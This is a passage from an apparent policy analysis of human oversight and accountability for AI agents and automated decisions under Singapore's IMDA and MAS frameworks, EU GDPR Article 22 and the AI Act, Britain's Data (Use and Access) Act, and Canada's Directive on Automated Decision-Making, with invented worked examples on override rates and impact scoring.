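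None of the three questions is about probability, so Dayos can address severe but unlikely harm, the box that the 2020 matrix left empty. It leaves severe and barely reversible actions to a human, however reliable the agent is. Dayos also has an answer for cases in which harm is severe and human review is impractical. If nobody can properly review an agent's security changes, the agent should not make them. That is easier for a company whose engineers already do the work than for one with too much work for people to handle.

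The weakest part of the scheme is the claim that first-tier errors cause no lasting damage. If the agent resets a password for an impostor or gives an employee access to the wrong folder, an engineer can revoke the access later, but by then the person may have read files they shouldn't have seen. Someone also has to notice the error first, and employees may never report having too much access, though they would complain at once about a new password that doesn't work.

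The audit could easily miss such a case. Suppose the agent handles 600 first-tier tickets between audits and gets six wrong. A reviewer who examines one record in ten will see an average of 0.6 mistakes, and often none. Reading the agent's stated reasons may not help much either, since IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did.

The tiers also depend on the agent classifying each ticket correctly. Granting an access request changes somebody's permissions, yet access requests are in the first tier and permission changes in the third, and the case study does not explain how the two are distinguished. If the agent puts a ticket in the wrong tier, the ticket skips the check meant for it. Dayos could reduce this risk by having the access system block certain changes from the agent, however the agent classifies the ticket. The case study reports the money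 saved but no error rates for any tier.

### Hiring and private banking

X0PA sells recruitment software whose AI agents score and interview candidates. Recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions at the main stages, including shortlisting and final selection. They see each candidate's matching score and the reasons for the ranking, and they can override the ranking. X0PA also trains recruiters and hiring managers on the agents' typical failures, such as misreading an unusual career path or missing context in an interview.

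This puts a human in the loop for the people who get hired, but may not fully do so for everyone else. If the agent ranks 500 applicants and a busy recruiter reads the top 30, the agent has in effect rejected the other 470, including anyone with an unusual career that it scored wrongly. The training helps only if recruiters also look at some of the low-scoring applicants.

OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives its agents less to decide. Its private banking subsidiary must establish where a client's wealth came from, and staff used to gather the evidence by hand. The agents now extract information from tax filings, company reports and property documents, draft a memo and check it. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they make no decisions on credit, risk or whether to accept the client.

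Staff review the work at several points, including just after the agents assess the financial documents. This timing helps keep errors from spreading. If an agent reads a dividend of $40,000 as $400,000, a reviewer who checks the figure against the document at this stage can correct it before the agents write a persuasive memo based on it. The same mistake would be harder to notice in a finished draft. As the case study describes the process, X0PA's recruiters have no such chance to check the inputs and must judge a score that already combines many small assessments.

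### Who answers for an agent

IMDA says that organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. It suggests that each organisation divide the work among four groups. Leaders decide what agents may be used for and set limits on their access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor them. Cybersecurity teams set basic protections and try to break them. Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

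PwC Singapore has done something similar for an application in which three agents draft sections of internal reports. One person, the use case owner, is accountable for the application's responsible use and for ensuring suitable human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, developers build and monitor the system, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. Naming an owner partly solves the problem of many hands, because one person is still accountable when every group says it did its part.

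The guidance is less clear about how to divide accountability between an organisation and its overseers. A Dayos engineer approves a fix based on the agent's summary. If the summary omits a log entry that would have revealed a mistake, the engineer may approve the fix in good faith. The person who decided that a summary was enough is then more accountable than the engineer, even though the engineer's name is on the approval.

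IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own verifiable identity, linked to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent cannot face consequences, so the last option works only if the chain continues until it reaches a person or an organisation. A more useful recommendation is that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. Otherwise a junior employee could use an agent to read files that the employee is not allowed to open.

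A deployer often cannot see how an agent bought from an outside supplier works or where its data goes. IMDA recommends logging what the agent does and having a contract that covers security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the supplier won't agree, the deployer should reconsider the purchase or restrict the agent. By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents that come with a vendor's software to that software, so that a mistake cannot spread to other systems.

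Companies can agree by contract which of them bears a loss, but a harmed customer is normally not a party to that contract, and courts decide separately who is bound by an agent's acts. Like its 2020 predecessor, the framework provides no forum in Bovens's sense. It recommends giving users enough information to hold the organisation accountable, but nobody can compel a company to do so.

### What an override rate can show

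To check that approvals still mean something, IMDA recommends tracking the override rate, the share of an agent's actions that human reviewers reject or change. It adds that a low rate "may signal rubber-stamping behaviours". It may also mean that the agent is good. Consider two invented companies whose agents each propose 1,000 actions:

| | Accurate agent, careful reviewer | Poor agent, rubber stamp |
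|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions proposed | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong actions the reviewer stops | 9 | 9 |
| Right actions the reviewer stops | 0 | 0 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong actions that take effect | 1 | 91 |

The rates are identical, though one reviewer catches 90% of the errors and the other 9%. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of right actions that the reviewer stops by mistake, then

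override rate = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

A company that knows only the rate has one equation with three unknowns, so it cannot work out *d*, the value it wants.

A high override rate doesn't prove careful review either. Suppose a reviewer of the accurate agent rejects one action in ten at random, without reading any of them. The 10% override rate looks diligent, but out of 1,000 actions, the reviewer stops only one of the ten wrong ones, along with 99 of the 990 right ones. Managers who set a target for the rate could easily get this behaviour.

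An expert could tell the two companies in the table apart by re-examining a random sample of 200 approved actions at each. The expert should expect to find 0.2 errors at the first company, so probably none, and about 18 at the second. A company can also measure *d* directly by planting mistakes among the requests and making sure that they cannot take effect. If the reviewer rejects 45 of 50 planted mistakes, *d* is around 90%, at least for mistakes like those.

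IMDA's other suggestions help somewhat. Response times are ambiguous in the same way, because a quick approval may reflect an easy case, but nobody can evaluate a long database command in two seconds. IMDA also recommends looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This works well if the company assigns requests at random, because all the reviewers then face the same error rate, and a large difference must come from the reviewers. But if the whole team is rubber-stamping, nobody will stand out.

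### The Monetary Authority's guidelines for banks

On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

*MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that institutions should meet Sections 3 and 4 of the guidelines, on oversight and systems for managing risk, from 7 October 2027. They should meet Sections 5 and 6, on controls over the life of an AI system and the institution's capability to use AI, by 7 October 2028. Boards and senior managers must provide effective oversight with clear accountabilities, including deciding how much risk the institution will accept.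 The threshold of harm is therefore a matter for the board, though MAS leaves institutions to work out how best to meet its expectations.

CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution is accountable for AI in the services it delivers, even when a third party developed, operates or provides it. A bank whose bought-in agent wrongly freezes accounts therefore cannot satisfy MAS by referring the regulator to the vendor. This may be hard on a bank with little power to make a large AI developer open its systems to inspection, but customers had no say in the bank's choice of supplier.

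Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the duties are proportionate to risk, so institutions can tailor their approach. Under the November 2025 draft, as Fintech News Singapore describes it, an institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and assess each by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. This assessment would determine the controls, including human oversight. A tool that summarises internal meetings would need few controls, while an agent that refuses mortgages by itself would need more, because it would score highly on both impact and reliance. The law firm Linklaters, in *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, found the draft less prescriptive than the European Union's AI Act, but detailed enough to require major compliance work. In March 2026,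 MAS also published a handbook with case studies, developed with a consortium of 24 financial firms.

Unlike MAS's notices and directions, its guidelines are not legally binding. Breaching them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty. But MAS considers how well an institution observes them when it assesses the institution's risk, and a bank it considers risky can expect closer supervision. MAS can also use its ordinary powers if poor control of AI leads a bank to break a binding rule. A shop that ignores IMDA's framework faces nothing comparable. Banks are therefore accountable to MAS for how they follow the guidelines, but not to the customer whose account is frozen.

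More specific rules for agents may follow. Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. Lim reports that MAS is already working with financial companies on safeguards for agents (*MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*, 2026). In November 2026, Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chair of MAS, made safe transactions by agents one of three national AI missions for finance (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

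The next day the managing director of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, advised consumers not to give agents the login details of their financial accounts, because there were too few safeguards to ensure that agents would act safely and follow instructions (AsiaOne, *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*, 2026). Here the customer deploys the agent, so the bank's own checkpoints may not help. An agent with the customer's password can do whatever the customer can do online, and if the bank cannot tell the two apart, it cannot hold the agent's payments for approval. Separate identities for agents, with their own spending limits, would let the bank hold those payments.

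## European and British law: from a default ban to permission with safeguards

The MAS guidelines give customers no claim against a Singapore bank that freezes their account by mistake, but customers in the European Union may have one under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article has three exceptions, and the Court of Justice of the European Union treats it as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects.

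National data protection authorities enforce the ban and can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. People can also sue for compensation. European law therefore has the forums and consequences that Bovens requires for accountability and that Singapore's voluntary frameworks lack.

Britain kept this rule when it left the EU, but has since replaced it with a general permission to automate decisions, subject to safeguards. The European Commission has also tried to loosen the EU's version.

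### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 protects only individuals, so a firm that is refused a loan cannot rely on it. It applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Under joint guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2018, a bank cannot avoid the article by hiring somebody to click "approve" on every refusal. Human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. A loan officer who has forty seconds for each file and sees only the score does not qualify, so the bank's refusals are still solely automated.

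The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic.

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, as when an agency stops a welfare benefit or a company cancels a contract. Decisions that don't change a person's rights can affect them just as much. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of automatically refusing an online credit application, which has a significant effect even though nobody has a right to a loan. The guidelines add university admissions and access to health care. Most advertising doesn't affect people this much, though the authorities think it could if, say, a company targeted high-interest loans at people already in debt.

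The threshold of harm therefore depends on the kind of effect a decision has on a person, not on the chance of error. A model that wrongly refuses one applicant in 10,000 needs an exception just as much as one that wrongly refuses one in five. A shop that recommends biscuits doesn't need one, however often its recommendations are wrong. Article 22 uses only the severity axis of Singapore's matrix, so its ban covers severe but improbable harm, the box that the matrix left empty.

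The drawback is that Article 22 gives a lender no reason to make its model more accurate, although other parts of the GDPR do to some extent, by requiring accurate data. Reversibility plays only a small role. The guidelines treat a long-lasting or permanent effect as a sign that the effect is significant.

### The exceptions

An organisation may automate a significant decision in three situations:

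- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A government might use the legal exception to let a tax authority detect fraud automatically. A bank would find it harder to rely on consent, because people must be free to refuse it. In practice, the bank would need to offer a human decision to anyone who preferred one.

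The contract exception depends on how "necessary" is interpreted. A strict reading would exclude almost everything, since banks made loans long before they had computers. The guidelines are less strict, but they do not accept automation as necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Their example is a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and cannot realistically find suitable candidates without first sifting them automatically. By the same reasoning, a bank with 20,000 loan applications a day has a better case than a bank with twenty. The necessity test therefore makes feasibility relevant in European law, whereas Singapore's 2020 framework addressed it only in a footnote.

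An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Using sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnicity, religion or trade union membership, also requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Under these exceptions, a person looks at the case only after the decision and only on request. In the invented mortgage example used earlier, 2% of refusals are mistaken and a reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 refusals, 20 are mistaken, and an officer who reviews every file beforehand catches ten of them. If the officer instead reviews a file only when the applicant contests the refusal, and one in five wrongly refused applicants does so, four mistaken refusals reach the officer, who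 corrects two. If 50 applicants contest in all, the bank pays for 50 reviews instead of 1,000, but 18 mistaken refusals stand instead of ten.

### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score and demanded that it delete entries OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lenders made decisions.

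The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 (case C-634/21). Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR and can include the result of a calculation.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led lenders to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score itself had a significant effect on the applicant.
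4. The score is therefore an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender had made a decision, the lender would have to explain it to OQ without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA, which did know, would have no such duty. By treating the score as a decision, the Court gave SCHUFA the duty to explain it.

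The ruling also makes it harder to escape Article 22 with a nominal reviewer. If a lender's officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision and needs its own exception. The contract exception fits badly because the applicant wants a contract with the lender, not the agency. Germany did have a law on credit scoring, but the German court doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the German court.

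How often lenders follow or override a score is an imperfect measure of their reliance on it and of their oversight. Loan officers may agree with nearly every score because it is accurate or because they never open the file. A court would therefore also need to know how long officers spend on a file, what they see, and whether they catch mistakes.

The ruling also creates a difficulty for credit agencies. Whether a score counts as a decision depends on how the customer uses it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. An agency can ask its customers how they use its scores but can't observe this directly. That burden seems justified to close the gap, since the agency chooses its customers, while applicants have no say in which agency scores them.

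### A right to an explanation

The right to contest a decision is of little use to people who don't know the reason for it. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances inadequate. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result. The GDPR's right of access entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but lawyers had long disagreed whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

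In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice held that the right to an explanation of an automated decision covers the individual result. The company must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have granted the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher or if she had missed no payments in the past year.

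This resembles the tracking test of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which also concerns what a system would do if the facts were different. Such an explanation can reveal a bad rule as well as a wrong input. If the bank has to tell an applicant that she would have received the loan had she lived in a different postcode, she has reason to contest the use of her postcode even though her address is correct.

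A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but it must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides by weighing the company's interests against the applicant's. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access altogether.

### The AI Act's list of uses

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead lists high-risk uses of AI in eight areas, including education, employment, border control and access to essential services. The list includes assessing people's creditworthiness and pricing life and health insurance, but not detecting financial fraud or pricing car insurance. A system for a listed purpose can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only minor work, such as sorting documents, that does not materially influence a decision. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people,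 such as those used for credit scoring.

The list includes systems that only make recommendations. If a bank's staff really weigh a credit score against other evidence before they decide, the decision may fall outside Article 22, but the scoring model is still high-risk under the AI Act. The Act therefore regulates human involvement, which under the GDPR is mainly a reason for Article 22 not to apply.

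Article 14 of the Act concerns design. A developer must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
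- stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles are needed, because a well-trained loan officer cannot oversee software that sends a refusal before the officer can open the file, and an override button is useless if the officer's manager counts every override as a mistake.

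A credit-scoring system whose reviewer could not overturn its output would be hard to reconcile with Article 14 of the AI Act, which lists overriding the output among the abilities an overseer should have. But the Act does not require a person to approve each decision. A bank could send refusals automatically while a supervisor watched and stepped in when necessary, which would put the human over the loop. The bank would still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, because no person would have considered most of the refusals. The Act also assumes that competent overseers with enough authority will notice the system's errors, which has to be tested by experiment.

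The Act also helps to address a problem that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe, in which engineers know a model's weaknesses but a bank does not. Developers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

These duties have not yet begun for credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council, which represents the member states, approved amendments to the Act on 29 June 2026. They postpone the rules for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply, authorities will be able to fine a deployer that neglects oversight up to €15 million or 3% of its turnover. The refused applicant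 does not receive the fine and would have to seek compensation another way, such as under the GDPR or, for some kinds of harm, product liability law.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The amendments to the AI Act were one half of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the EU's digital laws. The other half would amend the GDPR, and the EU's institutions have not yet agreed on it.

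The Commission wanted to change Article 22 in two ways. The first change would have replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" in the same three situations as before. The second would have let a company treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", even if a person could have made it.

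European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, opposed both changes. Its *Beyond Simplification* argued that the Commission was turning a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi expected automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

Changing the prohibition to a permission does not in itself alter which decisions are allowed, because "never, except in these three situations" means the same as "only in these three situations". The new wording could still affect doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, and in the SCHUFA case the Court relied on the present wording when it described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle.

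EDRi has a stronger case on necessity. Under the present guidelines, the bank with twenty applications a day would struggle to show that it needs full automation, since an officer could easily read them all. The Commission's text would make that possibility irrelevant. Its explanatory recital did say that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive, but this limit did not cover the choice between an automated method and a person.

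The Commission argued that companies need legal certainty. This argument has some merit. The contract exception would cover almost nothing if automation counted as unnecessary whenever a human could make the decision, and a company can hardly plan around the word "necessary" if it might mean anything from "impossible otherwise" to "more convenient". Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, called the clarification the most useful part of the Commission's changes to Article 22. Applicants would also have kept their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

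However, a legislator could give companies certainty without making human alternatives irrelevant. For example, it could allow automation where human review would cause unreasonable delay, or where a company has shown that its reviewers would not improve the decisions. Under either rule, the small bank would know whether it could automate, and the word "necessary" would still have some meaning.

### What happened to the proposal

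The member states initially rejected the changes. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, deleted the new Article 22 and the recital that explained it. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion and urged the Council not to reopen the question.

The Council reopened it within three months. Its text of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restored the recital in a new form. The new recital begins with the right not to be subject to automated decisions, but then states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. Barczentewicz points out that the Council kept the older wording of the right in the article and moved the clarification about contracts to the recital. A recital can influence how courts interpret a law but is not binding in the same way as an article, so the bank with twenty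 applications could cite the passage in its favour but could not rely on it as a rule.

The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), likewise set out a right, three exceptions and the usual safeguards. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had agreed their position on 21 October. If that position follows the June draft on this point, the Council wants to keep the ban in principle.

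The European Parliament still has to settle its position before it can negotiate with the member states, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, analyzes more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the privacy parts of the package. EU leaders wanted a deal by the end of 2026, but in June Barczentewicz thought adoption would probably slip into 2027. The original Article 22 remains the law until the package is adopted.

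Barczentewicz also objects to a less-noticed change. The Council's May text would have the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, write guidelines on when companies may make decisions under Article 22. Companies generally cannot challenge such guidance in court. An EU court dismissed Meta's challenge to one of the Board's opinions because the opinion had no binding legal effect, although Meta has appealed. Companies may still follow the guidance to avoid a fine, even though it is not binding. This creates a separate accountability problem, because the Board can shape the rules in practice without answering to a court for its guidance.

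Another part of the package could weaken the right to an explanation. CK's claim began with a request for access to personal data. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse such requests or charge for them if the person was abusing the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A borrower who was refused credit and wanted evidence for a discrimination claim might well have such a purpose. The Council's drafts are narrower because they would require the company to demonstrate an abusive intention. The May text's examples of abuse include offering to withdraw a request in return for some benefit. EDRi wants the law to add that a request is not abusive merely because it is broad or exploratory.

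Access requests matter to workers as well as borrowers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights. It also describes a European Trade Union Institute study that concluded the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission disagrees. Its justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, told a privacy conference in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean lowering standards" (Duball, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*).

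### Britain's general permission

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. An organisation can now make most kinds of significant decision about people automatically without having to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. It still needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data, which for a bank could be its legitimate interest in lending to people who will repay. But it can't rely on the Act's new list of pre-approved purposes, such as preventing crime.

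In return, the organisation must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. An EU bank that relies on the contract exception has much the same duties. The main difference is that the EU bank must first justify automating the decision.

The British rules are stricter if a decision relies even partly on sensitive data. The organisation then needs the person's explicit consent, or it must show both that the decision is necessary for a contract or authorised by law and that there is a substantial public interest. A lender could trigger these rules unintentionally if its model processes an applicant's bank statements, which may include a monthly payment to a trade union and so reveal union membership.

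This makes part of the threshold depend on the data behind a decision rather than its effect. A bank may freely automate a refusal based only on income and debts, even if the applicant loses a house as a result. A less serious but still significant decision faces tighter limits if it takes account of the person's health. Sensitive data deserve care because they make discrimination easier, but a model can also discriminate without them, for example by using postcodes, which may be a good guide to ethnicity.

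Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, developed its view under the earlier law. Its guidance on AI and data protection states that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. It also states that the review must be active, not token, so the officer with forty seconds would fail in Britain too.

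The ICO also has a statutory duty to balance privacy against innovation, competition and the prevention of crime, as Barczentewicz notes with approval. British courts may consider the SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings but need not follow them, because the Court of Justice decided both after Britain had left its jurisdiction. A British credit agency therefore has a better chance than SCHUFA had of persuading a court that only the lender made a decision.

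There is a reasonable case for the British approach. Many automated decisions are routine and accurate, and paying lawyers to fit them into an exception may not make anybody safer. A company could spend that money on better reviewers instead, but the general permission doesn't require it to, and the burden of finding mistakes falls mostly on people who have just received an unexplained refusal. In the mortgage example, 16 of the 20 wrongly refused applicants never complained.

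### One loan refusal under both laws

Suppose a nurse applies online at 11 p.m. for a loan to buy a used car. The bank's model refuses her within seconds, mainly because a credit agency has given her a low score. The agency counted only one of her two part-time jobs. The EU and British rules would apply as follows:

| | In the EU | In Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a significant, solely automated decision? | Yes | Yes |
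| What must the bank show before automating it? | That it is necessary for the contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent | An ordinary legal basis, such as legitimate interests |
| Has the credit agency also made a decision? | Yes, if the bank draws strongly on the score | Unsettled, since SCHUFA is not binding |
| What if the model uses sensitive data? | The bank also needs her explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest | The bank needs her explicit consent, or a contractual or legal ground and a substantial public interest |
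| What can she demand afterwards? | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and to contest the refusal, and an explanation of the result | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to make representations and contest the refusal |

The EU bank can probably argue that automation is necessary if it receives 20,000 applications a day, but if it receives only twenty, an officer should read the nurse's application before the bank refuses it. The officer might notice the second salary on her payslips. The British bank can automate the refusal however few applications it receives.

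Adding an officer who approves refusals without reading them would change nothing under either law. If the officer examines the file properly, neither Article 22 nor its British replacement applies to the bank's decision, and the nurse loses her special right to contest it. That is a strange result if the officer makes the same mistake as the model. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive partly corrects this for consumer loans. From 20 November 2026, borrowers can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person made the final decision.

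Suppose the nurse contests the refusal under European or British law, and three days later a loan officer sees both salaries and approves the loan. By then the seller has sold the car to someone else. She can claim compensation if the bank or the agency broke data protection law, perhaps by keeping inaccurate data about her income. If both followed the rules but the model's assessment of her was wrong, neither law entitles her to compensation for missing out on the car.

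## Canada's directive: a questionnaire that decides whether a human must decide

Canada's federal departments must score each system with a long questionnaire, whereas European law looks mainly at the kind of effect a decision has on a person. The score puts the system at one of four levels, and at the top two a person must make the final decision.

The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat is the staff of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government is run. The directive took effect in April 2019, and departments have had to comply since April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists three rounds of amendments, the latest on 24 June 2025.

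Unlike Singapore's frameworks, the directive binds the departments it covers. It also makes one official, normally the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting its requirements. Outsiders therefore know whom to ask if a system goes live without an assessment.

### Which systems it covers

The directive applies to technology that assists or replaces human judgement in an administrative decision, one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing benefit claims, appointing civil servants and authorising a new drug.

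Canada's directive covers a system even if it only gives an officer a score or a summary. Article 22 doesn't apply to a decision if a human reviewer really weighs the evidence, but in Canada the system still needs an assessment. The directive covers both software that learned from data and software that follows rules people wrote. It doesn't cover a program that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because the program doesn't replace anyone's judgement.

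About 97 federal institutions must comply. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits, is exempt because of its founding statute. The directive also excludes national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that departments have not significantly changed.

### From answers to a level

Before a system goes live, the department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current form has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions include how hard the software is to explain, how long its effects last and whether it uses personal data. The mitigation questions include whom the department consulted, how it checks its data for bias and how people can challenge a decision.

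The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points to get the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they reach 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw score. If they don't, take nothing off.
3. Divide the result by 169 and look up the level.

Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, a department with 62 mitigation points gets the whole deduction and one with 61 gets none of it.

The score ranges below are current, and the duties come from the 2023 text of the directive:

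| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Typical effects | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible and short-term | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | Irreversible and perpetual |
| Final decision | Software may make it | Software may make it | A person must make it | A person must make it |
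| Notice | None | In plain language | Also published details of the system | Also published details of the system |
| Explanation | Published, for common results | To each person refused | To each person refused | To each person refused |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

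At Levels III and IV, people must intervene at specific points during the process, not only sign off at the end. An explanation to someone who has lost a benefit must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), proposed that November, kept the line between Levels II and III. It would have added notice and a senior official's approval at Level I, and required departments to record every human override. The government describes the amendments it adopted in June 2025 more generally, as improving transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring. Peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

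### Scoring a heating allowance

Suppose a department wants software to grant or refuse a heating allowance of $150 a month. The maximum points here are real, and the department's points are invented:

| Area | Maximum | Heating allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 6 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 2 |
| Impact | 52 | 24 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| **Total** | **169** | **83** |

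The team has 50 mitigation points, which is too few for the deduction. Its score is therefore 83 out of 169, or 49.1%. That is Level II, so the software may refuse claims by itself.

Now suppose a colleague challenges the team's answer that the stakes are not very high. The team reasoned that $150 is a modest sum, but some claimants can't heat their homes without it. In IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), a form completed by Canada's immigration department, answering "yes" to the question about very high stakes adds four points. If it still does, changing the answer raises the score to 87, or 51.5%. That moves the system to Level III, where a person must make every final decision.

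A technical change could have the same effect, because using data from several sources also adds four points on the 2023 form. If the team had kept its original answer about the stakes but checked claimants' incomes against a second database, the score would again be 87. The second database might well prevent mistakes, and losing the allowance would be no worse for a claimant than before.

The team can return to Level II through mitigation. If it consults claimants' groups, improves its audit trail and completes a privacy assessment, it might raise its mitigation score from 50 to 62. It could then deduct 15% from its raw score of 87, leaving 73.95 points, or 43.8%, and the software could again refuse claims without human involvement. The same deduction would bring any raw score up to 99 below the Level III threshold.

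The deduction makes sense if the mitigation replaces what the human reviewer would have done. A quick and simple appeal might do that, at least for claimants who use it. A privacy assessment is worthwhile but does not identify people whom the software wrongly refused. The deduction is the same whichever questions earned the points. Meeting the directive's own requirements for each level, such as peer review, does not lower a system's level unless the department completes a new assessment with updated information.

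Adding up points across areas also weakens the link between the level and the harm. A system with the maximum score for impact and zero in the other areas would get 52 points, or 31%, which is Level II. A system that could do that much harm would probably score points elsewhere too, such as for using personal data. But even with the most severe and permanent effects on people that the form allows, it would need at least 33 points from other areas to get past 50%.

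Still, a numerical score has an advantage over Singapore's matrix, which has no numbers. Anyone can read the department's published answers and dispute the one about the stakes.

### Automating approvals only

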